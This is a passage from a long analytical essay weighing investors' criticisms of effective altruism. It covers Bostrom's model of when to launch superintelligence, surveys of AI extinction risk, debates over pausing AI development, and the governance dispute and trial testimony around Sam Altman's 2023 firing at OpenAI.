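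He then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. When the risk starts low, launching as soon as possible is usually best. When it starts higher, the best delay is typically under ten years. An early launch is best if safety research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research needs little time and waiting longer for slow research gains little. If the risk is extremely high and research makes almost no difference, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

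In a more realistic version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) first exists, because researchers can then study the real system. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

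Risk aversion favours a later launch. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. That lends some support to Khosla's remark about first-world luxury, but it shows only what would be prudent for poor people if the benefits reached them. Khosla offers no evidence that they share his impatience.

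One simplification makes the model favour an earlier launch. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year before the launch, to match the 40 years of life remaining. Only about 1 in 130 people actually die each year, so the model attributes some 200 million deaths to a year's delay, more than three times the true number. The error matters most for short delays, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

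In a preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, Bostrom warns that choosing the best date all things considered would require weighing factors he left out, chiefly future generations. He had argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces existential risk.

Some people who fear AI were still appalled by Bostrom's paper. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). That reading overlooks the pause that most of Bostrom's scenarios include at the point where he thinks it would do the most good. Bostrom also models a series of safety tests and finds it best to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He adds that tests are valuable only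 if the people in charge are willing to act on them. Andreessen's rule that any deceleration causes deaths would rule out waiting after a failed test.

Effective altruists had weighed the harm of delay before Bostrom's paper. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, on the movement's forum, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author found this worrying, because selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

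### How large the risk is, and whether waiting reduces it

The break-even calculation shows why Khosla and the people he criticises reach opposite conclusions. The next table gives the proportion of the total risk that a year's delay would have to remove for its benefits to equal its harms, counting only people alive now.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Needed if AI would prevent all deaths | Needed if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
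|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Khosla's asteroid) | More than the whole risk | More than the whole risk |
| 1 per cent | 75 per cent of it | 7.5 per cent of it |
| 10 per cent | 7.5 per cent of it | 0.75 per cent of it |
| 25 per cent | 3 per cent of it | 0.3 per cent of it |

If the danger is as unlikely as an asteroid strike, no delay can be worthwhile, however well people use the time. If the probability is 25 per cent, a year of mildly useful research would be enough to justify a delay.

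The bottom row is close to what leaders in AI safety believe. *Survey of AI safety* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Some thought extinction much less likely than disempowerment. The high median is unsurprising because the organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks. One critic in the comments guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject.

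Estimates from a broader group varied far more. Another comment on the survey cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Khosla's asteroid comparison is therefore within the range of informed opinion, though at its edge. The estimates span the whole table, so the arithmetic can't settle the dispute until somebody narrows the range.

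Even a large risk does not justify delay unless delay reduces it. In his slides, Khosla rules out treaties on the grounds that nobody can verify how others use AI and that "we can't trust xi & putin". If he is right, an American pause might only change who builds superintelligence first. His point about verification is stronger for using AI, which people can easily hide, than for training the largest models, which takes enormous data centres.

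A pause could also fail for reasons unrelated to China. Governments might impose it too early and find the public unwilling to accept another when one mattered more. They might exempt the military, and so move the most dangerous work out of outsiders' view. Denkenberger worried that a pause might become permanent, or that AI might be more dangerous when development resumed.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people who accept that survival might require restraint but refuse to consider it are in effect planning to die. The essay mainly argues that governments and companies should have the option of restraint in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is a good argument for preparing to slow down, but it does not show that slowing down would work.

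It also matters what people want to delay. When Andreessen wrote about lives lost to deceleration, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives AI might end. Doctors and teachers could still use existing models during a pause in building more powerful ones. Khosla could fairly answer that stronger models would make better doctors, and Bostrom's centuries of extra life probably do require superintelligence. But the more existing AI can do for patients, the fewer deaths critics can attribute to a pause in training stronger models.

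Some proposed delays are so long that they could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end all deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to be justified. Someone who put the risk at 25 per cent could believe in a cut that large, but someone who put it at 5 per cent could not justify the delay unless they also counted future generations or expected less from the technology.

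### Whether "decel" is a fair label

The insult "decel", which Brian Armstrong and others used in 2023, implies that effective altruists want AI to slow down. Denkenberger polled readers of the movement's forum in August 2025, after people at each extreme of the AI debate had accused effective altruists of being at the other. Of the 39 who voted on AI policy, about 13 per cent thought nobody should ever build AGI and 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now. Another 21 per cent favoured a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached, and 31 per cent preferred other regulation. The remaining tenth split evenly between neutrality and speeding up AI at a safer American lab.

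The label therefore fits about 15 of the 39 without qualification, and a majority if it also includes people who would pause AI only under certain conditions. But 39 volunteers can't represent the whole movement, as Denkenberger acknowledges, and people with strong opinions about slowing AI had the most reason to vote.

A second question, about personal conduct, drew 27 votes and more permissive answers. Between 67 and 74 per cent thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. Only about 7 per cent thought it wrong to use AI at all. These results would be unlikely if the movement were opposed to the technology.

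By 2026 a willingness to slow AI development did little to distinguish effective altruists from the people who run AI companies. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, The Irish Times, 2026). In late July Sam Altman said he had discussed a need to slow AI development, though no single lab could risk slowing down alone (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

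*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* as a request for tools to slow AI if necessary. On the day of publication, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google (thezvi, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Critics would expect Anthropic's share to be the highest, because it has the closest ties to effective altruism of the three. But the percentages are rough, since the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and hundreds of the signatories worked at companies that had distanced themselves from the movement or had never been part of it.

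### The movement's record on growth

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has spent money on speeding up technology as well as on making AI safe. In its reply to David Sacks, it told Roytburg that progress in technology and science had "drastically improved human well-being". In March 2025 it had already launched a fund to spend at least $120 million over three years on economic growth and scientific progress, as described in Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025).

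According to the announcement, regulation, even when "well-intentioned", causes scarcity, high costs and slow progress. Much of the announcement is close to Andreessen's own views. The fund's plans include making it easier to build houses and energy infrastructure, and reforming clinical trials. One contributor was Patrick Collison, the Stripe co-founder who helped start the Progress Studies movement, whose members study how to make technology and living standards advance faster.

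The fund built on Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. Since 2015, Open Philanthropy had given almost $27 million to campaigns for more housing. One recipient helped pass a reform that New York's planners expect to produce 80,000 more homes over 15 years. Since 2021, it had also given more than $20 million to projects meant to speed up science and innovation, including founding support for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* adds that the organization supported the late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine that health workers are now giving to children.

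These sums are small beside the foundation's spending on AI safety. The growth fund averages $40 million a year. The foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025 and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Paying scientists to make AI controllable does not slow AI down, and may speed up adoption if companies and customers trust it more.

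In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it had put Caleb Watney, who came from the Institute for Progress, in charge of both its American AI policy work and its growth fund. An organisation hostile to technology would be unlikely to combine those jobs. Khosla might still reply that housing and vaccines are irrelevant if the same people hold back AI, the one invention he thinks could give everyone a doctor. He would then have dropped the claim that effective altruists oppose progress in general and would be disagreeing with them only about AI.

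### The accusation that effective altruists sped AI up

Critics on the other side accuse effective altruists of helping to start the race they fear. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky belongs more to the rationalists than to effective altruism. But the first people to take the danger of superintelligence seriously also made others aware that it might be possible.

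Safety research produced useful technology. In 2017 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher close to effective altruism, led a paper on training AI systems with human judgments about which of two behaviours is better. He wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions and hold a conversation, which helped it become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

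Donors to the movement helped finance Anthropic too. Jaan Tallinn led its first major funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. The movement also supplied people, such as Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. A respondent to *Survey of AI safety* thought most fellowships in the field "act as internship programmes for the labs", and considered this fine but not enough. Campaigners for a pause say that effective altruists have joined the companies they ought to oppose.

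The usual defence is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should help build it. Denkenberger thought a safety-minded person would do more good than harm by joining even a less careful lab, despite some risk that the job would corrupt their values. The defence is more plausible for one safety researcher than for a whole company, since every company that competes at the frontier gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

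Effective altruism also has a financial reason to want the AI industry to grow, because its causes stand to receive a large share of the profits. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to be one of the main channels for the new money, though its chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation".

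Nobody knows how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of effective altruists. Google researchers, not effective altruists, published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and large companies had ample commercial reasons to develop it. If the movement did bring AI forward by a year, it would deserve credit for saving up to 60 million lives on Khosla's view of the risks and benefits. Someone who accepts the 25 per cent estimate common among AI safety leaders would instead conclude that the movement gave up a year in which researchers might have made the technology safer.

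## The charge that effective altruists are unfit to govern companies

In 2023 and 2024 more investors and founders called OpenAI's directors unfit to govern than made any other charge, though several did so without mentioning effective altruism. None of them set out the argument in full. Taken together, the remarks of Vinod Khosla, Brian Armstrong and David Sacks amount to roughly this:

1. Directors govern a company well only if they have money at stake in it or have built companies themselves.
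2. Effective altruists put an abstract good, such as the future of humanity, above the company.
3. Effective altruists who become directors will therefore destroy value.
4. Founders and investors should keep them off boards.

Khosla did the most to support the first premise. He wrote in The Information that the weekend illustrated how "the wrong boards can damage companies", and he complained about Helen Toner's job title, which he thought was no substitute for experience building companies. In December he told the NZ Herald that people who speculate about AI catastrophe from ivory towers "have nothing to lose". He wanted founders to lead, but in these statements he did not ask OpenAI to stop being a nonprofit, and he thought its new board could handle AI with care.

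In advice reproduced by Blockchain Tipsheet, Armstrong said that any company Altman and Greg Brockman might start next should have no nonprofit board, no effective altruists, and a founder who keeps control. Sacks wanted an ordinary corporation whose directors owned shares. He returned to the subject that week on This Week in Startups, a podcast for founders. The chapter list for the episode, *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), includes Silicon Valley's "battle-tested standard structure" and why nobody should innovate on it.

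Armstrong's remedy conflicts with Sacks's, because a founder with control can ignore investors, while investors with control can fire a founder. Ron Conway had compared OpenAI's board to the one that pushed Steve Jobs out of Apple in 1985. That Apple board had "skin in the game", since its members included the venture capitalist Arthur Rock and Mike Markkula, one of Apple's largest shareholders.

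### How the directors handled the firing

The best evidence for the charge is how badly the four directors carried out their decision. They gave Microsoft almost no warning, although OpenAI could hardly function without it. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft may not have delivered all of the at least $13 billion it had committed since 2019. The directors should have worked out how Microsoft might respond before they removed the chief executive. Within three days Satya Nadella had offered Altman a new research division that OpenAI's staff could join.

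CNBC's *Sam Altman's back* lists Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Microsoft as investors that had no seat on the board but pushed for Altman's return. The directors were right that none of these firms could outvote them, but no bylaw could make staff stay or investors put in more money.

This Week in Startups pointed out that some employees' visas depended on their jobs at OpenAI, which might have kept them from leaving even if they wanted to. There is no sign that the directors had planned for this.

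The board members also failed to explain themselves. Toner later said the board had to act behind Altman's back because he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent it, as quoted in TechYes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*. That is a good reason for keeping the plan from Altman, and perhaps from Microsoft, which might have told him, but it doesn't explain why the board had so little to tell the staff on Saturday, a day after Altman found out.

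The firing also nearly failed by the charity's own standard. OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent a single for-profit company from controlling the most powerful AI. If the staff had carried out their threat, most of OpenAI's researchers would have moved to Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit in charge of very little. This criticism is harder to answer than Armstrong's, which relies on the share price and which a defender of the directors might answer by saying that a charity's board need not please investors.

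Jaan Tallinn, who has funded both AI startups and nonprofits linked to effective altruism, conceded part of the charge. He told the news site Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not count on them to work as intended. Semafor presented this as doubt about running companies on effective altruist principles. Some effective altruists objected that Tallinn had only called such voluntary safeguards insufficient, and his wording supports their reading.

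If the problem is that such schemes are voluntary and fragile, one solution is to back them with law. Armstrong wanted founders to avoid "nonsensical regulation" and would have disliked a legal requirement even more than a nonprofit board.

### What the directors owed investors

Armstrong put the damage at $80 billion. Financial damage would be a natural way to judge the directors of an ordinary company, who are supposed to serve the company and its shareholders. But Alnoor Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, explains that a charity's directors are responsible for upholding its mission.

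OpenAI had extended this duty to its for-profit arm. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign critical of the company's later restructuring, quotes the arm's operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission and the principles in OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that duty. The argument's second premise, that effective altruists put an abstract good above the company, therefore describes what the law required of every OpenAI director, including Altman.

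A fall in the value of the shares could count against the directors, though it could not by itself prove that they had breached their duty. Directors of a nonprofit must take reasonable care over their decisions, and OpenAI needed investors' money to pursue its mission. Even a director who cared only about the mission would have had a strong reason not to frighten investors away without good cause.

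OpenAI kept its valuation after the crisis. All-In Predictions' *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained* (2025), a page that scores forecasts from the podcast Sacks co-hosts, records that employees completed their delayed share sale in February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation. This does not vindicate the directors, since the sale might well have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

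The investors had also accepted the terms in writing. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it said all investors and employees sign agreements putting the charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A big purple box at the start of the paperwork drew attention to this condition. OpenAI said it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. In a later operating agreement, it advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

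The 2019 announcement lists Khosla Ventures as an investor and Holden Karnofsky as a director. Karnofsky, then leading Open Philanthropy, was a far more prominent effective altruist than Toner or Tasha McCauley. McCauley was also on the board by then. Khosla's firm had therefore backed a company with effective altruists on its board four years before he blamed their "religion" for the crisis.

He knew that OpenAI was an unusual investment. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying its governance made it "almost impossible to diligence", meaning to check properly before investing. He still made an initial investment twice as large as any other he had made in 40 years.

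On 15 November 2023, two days before the firing, an interviewer at an AI conference asked Khosla whether the nonprofit structure had worried him. Khosla replied that people "get hung up on structure", called this the wrong way to look at an attempt to change the world, and asked who cares. He said there was not much negotiation, and that the cap on profits was fine because he could still turn $50 million into $5 billion. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023) released the recording after the crisis.

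This is embarrassing in hindsight, but it does not quite contradict the op-ed Khosla wrote the following week. He said in the same interview that the investment was "clearly a bet on Sam", and the op-ed complained about the people on the board, not the rules that gave them power. But those rules let a majority of directors fire Altman, and by choosing not to worry about them, Khosla took the risk that directors would use them.

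Reid Hoffman had been more cautious with other people's money. Earlier at the same conference, he recalled telling Greylock, his venture capital firm, that OpenAI had no business model and no plan for bringing a product to market. He invested through his charitable foundation instead of the firm. The foundation suited an investment that OpenAI later compared to a donation.

Armstrong was rash to predict that the investors would sue the board "to high heaven", given what they had signed. The case that went to trial in 2026 came from Elon Musk, who accused Altman of stealing a charity. KQED reported that Musk lost. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit arm had taken effective control of the nonprofit, and pointed out that the state can seek to dissolve a charity that fails to carry out its purposes. Musk and Public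 Citizen both complained that commercial interests had too much influence over OpenAI, which is the opposite of Armstrong's complaint.

### Whether a stake makes a better director

Most of the directors who fired Altman had the business experience that the first premise requires. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, as TechCentral notes. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. Toner was the exception, but the other three voted as she did.

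The board's make-up did have a weakness, though. Platformer observes that the board had always mixed corporate and public interests, but had arguably tilted away from the corporate ones by the time of the firing. Hoffman, who left in March 2023, had money in OpenAI through his foundation and sat on Microsoft's board. Had he stayed, he might have warned the others how Microsoft would react.

Sacks wanted much more than one or two directors like Hoffman. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Under Sacks's plan, people with stakes would have made those decisions.

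Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on who bears the losses. Khosla told Newcomer's audience that an investor in OpenAI could lose their original stake or get back 100 times as much. Someone who placed 50 equal bets on those terms and lost 49 of them would still double their money. Such an investor has reason to want every company in the portfolio to take big risks.

Giving directors a financial stake works well enough when the losses fall only on shareholders. But when a company's products could hurt other people, those directors have a financial reason to accept more danger than the public would. OpenAI's founders wanted most directors to have no stake because they thought their products might cause such harm. Khosla considers the danger remote and would see little point in the precaution. The disagreement about who should sit on the board therefore depends partly on how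 each side judges AI risk.

Altman himself had described a drawback of Armstrong's alternative, founder control, when he told Bloomberg that "no one person should be trusted here," a remark Fortune (2023) recalled during the crisis. He also often mentioned that the board could fire him. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought it would be a bad sign if investors could overpower that board so easily. Governance experts told TechCentral that Altman's return might leave fewer checks on his power.

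Sacks expected this too. On 1 December he predicted that Altman would "consolidate his control" within months, because the staff were loyal to him and the board had no choice. He asked why Altman wouldn't get everything he wanted.

FTX is a difficult case for both sides. Sam Bankman-Fried is the best example of an effective altruist who was unfit to run a company, but he was also a founder in full control, with no independent board strong enough to stop him. Armstrong's advice would have protected him as a founder even though it would have kept him out as an effective altruist.

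### Three different complaints

The critics combined separate complaints about four directors, about nonprofit control and about effective altruism. An investor could accept any one of these complaints and reject the other two.

The complaint about the directors has the most support, and it doesn't depend on any claim about their philosophy. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, blamed the crisis on years of fighting among board members over matters that had not been very important until ChatGPT raised the stakes. Khosla weakened his own explanation, that the directors were acting on a religion, when he told the NZ Herald that they "personally didn't like Sam" and that there was "nothing high-minded about what they did".

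D'Angelo and Sutskever had no known ties to effective altruism, and they were as responsible as Toner and McCauley for the lack of preparation. Boards of experienced businesspeople make comparable mistakes. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's directors, who included Marc Andreessen, hired Léo Apotheker as chief executive although most of them had never met him, and they dismissed him after eleven months.

Critics of nonprofit control can point to investors' later demands. In December 2024, OpenAI explained why it wanted to restructure, saying that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A company that cannot raise money on its existing terms has a real problem, even if its investors once accepted those terms.

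Other observers thought the nonprofit had too little power. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes extremely rich people, including Khosla, overturning a personnel decision they disliked. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explains in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the nonprofit's original employees had all moved to the for-profit arm, so hardly anyone was left to defend the charity from inside. Both criticisms could be right, because a governance structure can deter investors without restraining them.

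OpenAI settled on a compromise in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that investors now own ordinary shares, with no cap on their value. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of the company at the time of the change and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, nearly six times its valuation during the crisis. Most of that growth came while the old nonprofit board still had full control, though some investors may have been expecting the restructuring.

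On safety and security, the directors must still consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. But the campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and may find it difficult to keep the two duties separate.

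The complaint about effective altruism itself has the least support. Keeping a whole movement off company boards would be justified only if effective altruists governed worse than other directors, and Khosla, Armstrong and Sacks offered no such comparison. The movement's record in business is mixed. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Tallinn co-founded Skype, both before effective altruism existed. Bankman-Fried's company ended in fraud. Anthropic, whose early staff and funders had many ties to the movement, became one of the most valuable AI companies in the world.

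*Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the character of the movement's leaders, calling them "all too prone to ethical lapses". Bankman-Fried's crimes make this hard to dismiss, but the main complaint against OpenAI's directors was that they were secretive and clumsy, not that they enriched themselves.

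In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, the entrepreneur Tom Chavez agreed that chaos follows when a board's aims differ from those of managers and investors, but he did not want fewer philosophers on the board. He proposed adding a philosopher of mind, a data ethicist, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist and a political strategist.

OpenAI later put another person close to effective altruism on its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. He became a director of the OpenAI Foundation and a member of its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore has a say in whether OpenAI's models are safe to release but cannot vote on the company's ordinary business.

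## Was the firing an act of effective altruism?

Vinod Khosla and Mike Solana blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's firing while the directors were still refusing to explain it. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati have since described the events under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

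### The four directors' ties

Toner had the closest ties to the movement. She used to head Effective Altruism Melbourne, according to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023), and also worked at Open Philanthropy. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November 2023, Obsolete found 87 mentions of Toner and 24 of McCauley on the movement's main forum.

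Sources disagree about Adam D'Angelo's ties to effective altruism. During the week of the crisis, the news site Semafor counted him as a third director with "deep ties" to the movement, citing his work with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, his seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and the similar concerns he had expressed about AI. Obsolete found no mention of D'Angelo on the forum, and none of the long-time effective altruists its author asked thought he was one. His documented connection is to Moskovitz, a donor he knew through business, as did much of Facebook's early staff.

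Semafor called Sutskever's views on AI "generally sympathetic" to effective altruism. Obsolete replied that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, had no known ties to the movement. When a lawyer asked him in an October 2025 deposition whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, he said he had only "vague knowledge of that".

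Removing a director took four of the board's six votes. Altman and Greg Brockman were the targets, so Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever all had to agree. Counting the effective altruists among them therefore can't settle whether the movement was responsible, and the directors' reasons matter more.

### Toner's paper and the talks with Anthropic

In October 2023 Toner, then an OpenAI director, and two co-authors published a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable by accepting some loss. The paper praised Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT seemed to have set off among rivals.

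Altman was angry. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email reported by the *New York Times* and quoted by Futurism. Toner defended the paper as academic work but told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better. Sutskever testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported removing her.

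The paper is good evidence that Toner valued caution, as many effective altruists do. It is weaker evidence about the firing, since Sutskever, who first proposed acting against Altman, disliked the paper. He also testified that he had not talked to Toner or McCauley very often in 2023 before he raised his concerns, which doesn't fit the idea of a bloc.

Sutskever also described a meeting after the firing at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled that Toner replied, in even blunter terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. Her reply sounds like fanaticism to an investor, although OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that it might merge with another organisation and leave them with nothing. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with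 Toner, but he was sure that these were not such circumstances. Toner also made the remark after the vote, so it shows what she was willing to risk but not why she wanted Altman out.

The strongest evidence for the investors' theory became public long after they proposed it. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei being excited about the idea on a call but raising practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but the other directors were much more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

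If Sutskever remembers correctly, a day or two after dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, some of the directors were prepared to hand OpenAI to a company whose early staff and funders included many effective altruists. Critics can reasonably find that alarming. But D'Angelo apparently did not oppose the merger either, and the directors were running out of people who could lead OpenAI. They reportedly also approached Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Neither is known as an effective altruist, and both declined.

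### The complaints that Sutskever and Murati collected

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened because several directors left. In 2023, the "Beff Jezos" account claimed that effective altruists were carrying out a long-standing plan to infiltrate and subvert the company. The closest thing to such a plan in the testimony was Sutskever's, but he was a co-founder from outside the movement. He also objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible.

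Sutskever took his concerns to Toner first. They included Altman's tendency to pit senior employees against each other, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. After further discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots as evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who had the weakest ties to effective altruism of the three.

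Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

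Most of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer, who has no known ties to effective altruism. Hagey reports that after Murati raised problems directly with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she did not intend to take her criticisms to the board. Murati testified that Altman undermined her ability to do her job and told people what they wanted to hear, according to trial notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

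Some of the complaints concerned safety reviews. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book, describes another case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

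A third incident was the use of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

The incidents lend some support to people who think fear of AI influenced the vote, because directors who thought AI was harmless might have been less troubled by a skipped review. At the trial, Sutskever himself connected Altman's conduct to AI safety, saying it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to a wire report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. But he was objecting to dishonesty in a company that does dangerous work. An airline's directors would also object if their chief executive misreported an inspection, whatever they thought about charity or the long-run future.

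Other complaints had little to do with safety. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

Shivon Zilis, who left the board in early 2023, similarly told the court that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about hearing nothing before ChatGPT came out. She was also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Zilis is close to Musk, who was suing Altman, so she was not a neutral witness. But she wasn't defending effective altruism, and she had objected to the same lack of information as Toner had.

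### Altman's attempt to remove Toner

Altman responded to Toner's paper by approaching other directors one at a time about replacing her. McCauley testified that Altman falsely told another director she wanted Toner to leave. When the directors compared what he had told them, some concluded that he was playing them off against one another. A person familiar with his side told the *New Yorker* that Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove Toner but denied trying to manipulate the board.

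This episode helps explain why the directors acted so suddenly. They held four of the six seats, but if Toner had left and Altman's allies had filled the vacancies, the remaining three would have lost their majority. The episode also gave Toner a personal motive, since she could expect to lose her seat if Altman stayed. The testimony about personal conflict supports Khosla's remark that there was "nothing high-minded" about the firing more than his claim that the directors were following a religion.

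Effective altruism had some part in this fight, because Toner's views on AI influenced the paper that started it. But the other directors' grievance was that Altman had deceived them about a colleague, which they could have resented just as much if the paper had been on another subject.

### How reliable the complaints were

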